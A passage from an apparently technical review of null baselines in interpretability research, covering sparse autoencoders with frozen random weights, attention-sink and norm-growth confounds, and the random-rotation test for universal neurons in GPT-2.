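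The paper's own significance tests are also less favourable to the baselines. Across two SAE designs, three layers and five baseline variants, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on sparse probing and in 20 on causal editing. The differences in the other comparisons may be real but too small to detect with three runs per version.

Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores depend only on when a feature fires. An SAE with a frozen random decoder can still learn this through its encoder, so its high scores are less surprising and it is a weak baseline for both metrics. An SAE with a frozen random encoder is a better baseline, and it scores lower. Its probing score of 0.638 is close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues report for single entries of the residual stream at the same layer, and only about 30% of its features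 had interpretability scores above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any unit vector perpendicular to r. Training can therefore give d a cosine of 0.6 with a direction of its choice. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random dictionary has essentially no chance of containing a vector within the allowed range of a given feature. That rules out exact recovery, but a cosine of 0.6 could still be enough to be useful. When they raised the required cosine to 0.95, which still allows 0.31 in a learned direction, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

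Good evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a high score doesn't prove an SAE has found the model's true features. Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features that varied widely in frequency. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

### What random weights leave uncorrected

An untrained network has the same causal mask as a trained one, so its attention output also declines with token position. This made it informative in the brain-prediction studies, where position and sentence length explained most of what small untrained models could predict. But it is a poor control for effects that appear only during training, including attention sinks and most of the growth in activation norms.

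Suppose a researcher measures how much attention the last token of a 100-token prompt pays to a ten-token instruction at the start. In an untrained network with nearly even attention, each head puts about 0.1 of its attention on the instruction. In the trained network, a head with 0.7 of its attention on the first token scores at least 0.7, regardless of the instruction's content. That score will be higher than in every untrained network, so the test will be significant, but the difference comes from the attention sink at the first token.

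Norm growth across layers can also make correlations misleading when untrained networks are the baseline. In a freshly initialized network, every block receives a normalized input and usually starts with weights of similar size, so late heads probably don't write much longer vectors than early ones. Two scores that both follow output norm will therefore correlate across layers much more in the trained model than in the untrained one. Comparing the two networks would make this shared trend look like a finding, while a within-layer permutation would expose it.

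The randomization schemes differ on these points:

| Baseline | Also keeps | Sinks | Norm growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh starting weights | Architecture and causal mask only | Lost | Mostly lost |
| Random weights with the trained mean and variance | Overall size of each matrix | Lost | Partly kept |
| The same, with embeddings kept | Learned similarities between words | Lost | Partly kept |
| Trained weights shuffled within each matrix | Every individual weight value | Probably lost | Partly kept |

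The entries for norm growth follow from the size of the weights. If the weights in the value and output matrices get larger with depth, as they do in GPT-2 XL, random matrices with weights of the same size will also write longer vectors in later layers. Heap and colleagues found that the total activation of SAE features was closer to the trained model's in the re-randomized versions than in the step-0 model, especially for larger models, and they suspect this is due to the size of the weights. But random weights of matching size can't reproduce growth that depends on how the weights are arranged, such as the rising share of active neurons in GPT-2 XL's early MLPs.

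Larger random weights also concentrate attention on fewer tokens. In the random network of Chi and colleagues, the standard deviation of the attention scores is proportional to σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the weights. At σ = 0.02, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.09, and a token scoring two standard deviations above average gets 1.2 times as much attention as an average token. At σ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 2.2, and the same token gets more than 80 times as much. Fresh and re-randomized networks could therefore have very different attention entropies, and a trained head might look focused compared with one baseline and diffuse compared with the other.

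Keeping the trained embeddings in the baseline does more to change which claim it tests than to improve its match with the trained model. This baseline suits the claim that a model's layers add something to its word vectors, as in the test with place names, but it would be too strict for the claim that the whole model learned geography, because some of that knowledge is in the embeddings.

Shuffling trained weights preserves rare, very large values that a Gaussian draw would almost never produce. But the attention sink in GPT-2 depends on large values being in particular places, so that the first token's key points along the query bias, and shuffling destroys that alignment. To control for sinks, a researcher has to keep the trained network and remove the sink from the score.

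### Rotating the neuron basis

Rotation asks whether individual neurons are special, or whether any direction in the layer would do as well. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used it to look for neurons that reappear in models trained from different random starting weights. They had five versions of GPT-2 medium and recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens. For each neuron i in the first model, they then did the following:

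1. Find the neuron in another model whose activations correlate most strongly with those of neuron i.
2. Replace each layer's activations V in the other model with RV, where R is a random matrix, so that each new coordinate is a random mixture of the layer's neurons.
3. Find the mixture that correlates most strongly with neuron i.
4. Subtract the second correlation from the first, and average the difference over the four other models.

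The result is the neuron's excess correlation,

excessᵢ = (1/4) Σₘ [maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, vⱼ) − maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, (RV)ⱼ)].

Both searches cover the same number of candidates, so the subtraction also corrects for at least some of the inflation from choosing the best match. Mixing each layer separately keeps the candidates' depths the same.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary. Many of the neurons above it have simple interpretations. The most common kind fires on a particular word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters have a neuron that responds mainly to that letter.

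An exact rotation preserves the length of every activation vector and the distances between them. It also preserves everything a linear probe can read, because rotating the probe's weights along with the activations gives the same output:

(Rw)·(Rx) = w·x.

Méloux and colleagues list random rotations among their possible null models, but for an ordinary linear probe this one would be useless, since the accuracy would not change. Rotation is informative only for statistics that depend on individual neurons. (The matrix that Gurnee and colleagues used has independent Gaussian entries, so it is only approximately a rotation. For their purpose this matters little, because each row still gives a random mixture.)

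A random rotation spreads a signal from one neuron across the whole layer. Suppose neuron i has a perfect counterpart in another model, and the 4,096 neurons in the counterpart's layer are uncorrelated and equally variable. After that layer is rotated, the counterpart's correlation with each of the 4,096 new coordinates has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The largest of these correlations would be only about 0.06, so the excess correlation would be 1 − 0.06, or 0.94.

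The random-mixture baseline can overcorrect for a signal that the whole layer shares. Suppose every neuron in both models has a correlation of 0.5 with some common signal, such as position in the text, and is otherwise independent. Two neurons from different models then correlate at 0.25. Some random mixtures add up the common signal while the independent parts partly cancel, so the best of 4,096 mixtures would correlate with neuron i at about 0.45. The excess correlation is then about 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20.

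The baseline therefore corrects for position when the signal is spread over a layer, but not when a few neurons carry most of it. The neurons that passed include positional neurons like those Voita and colleagues described, mostly in the first three layers. Gurnee and colleagues also mention 105 neurons that respond to the start-of-sequence marker. These neurons may well be universal in the intended sense, since they recur across models, but their correlations are not evidence of a shared response to content. Subtracting each neuron's average activation at each position before computing the correlations would remove most of the effect of position.
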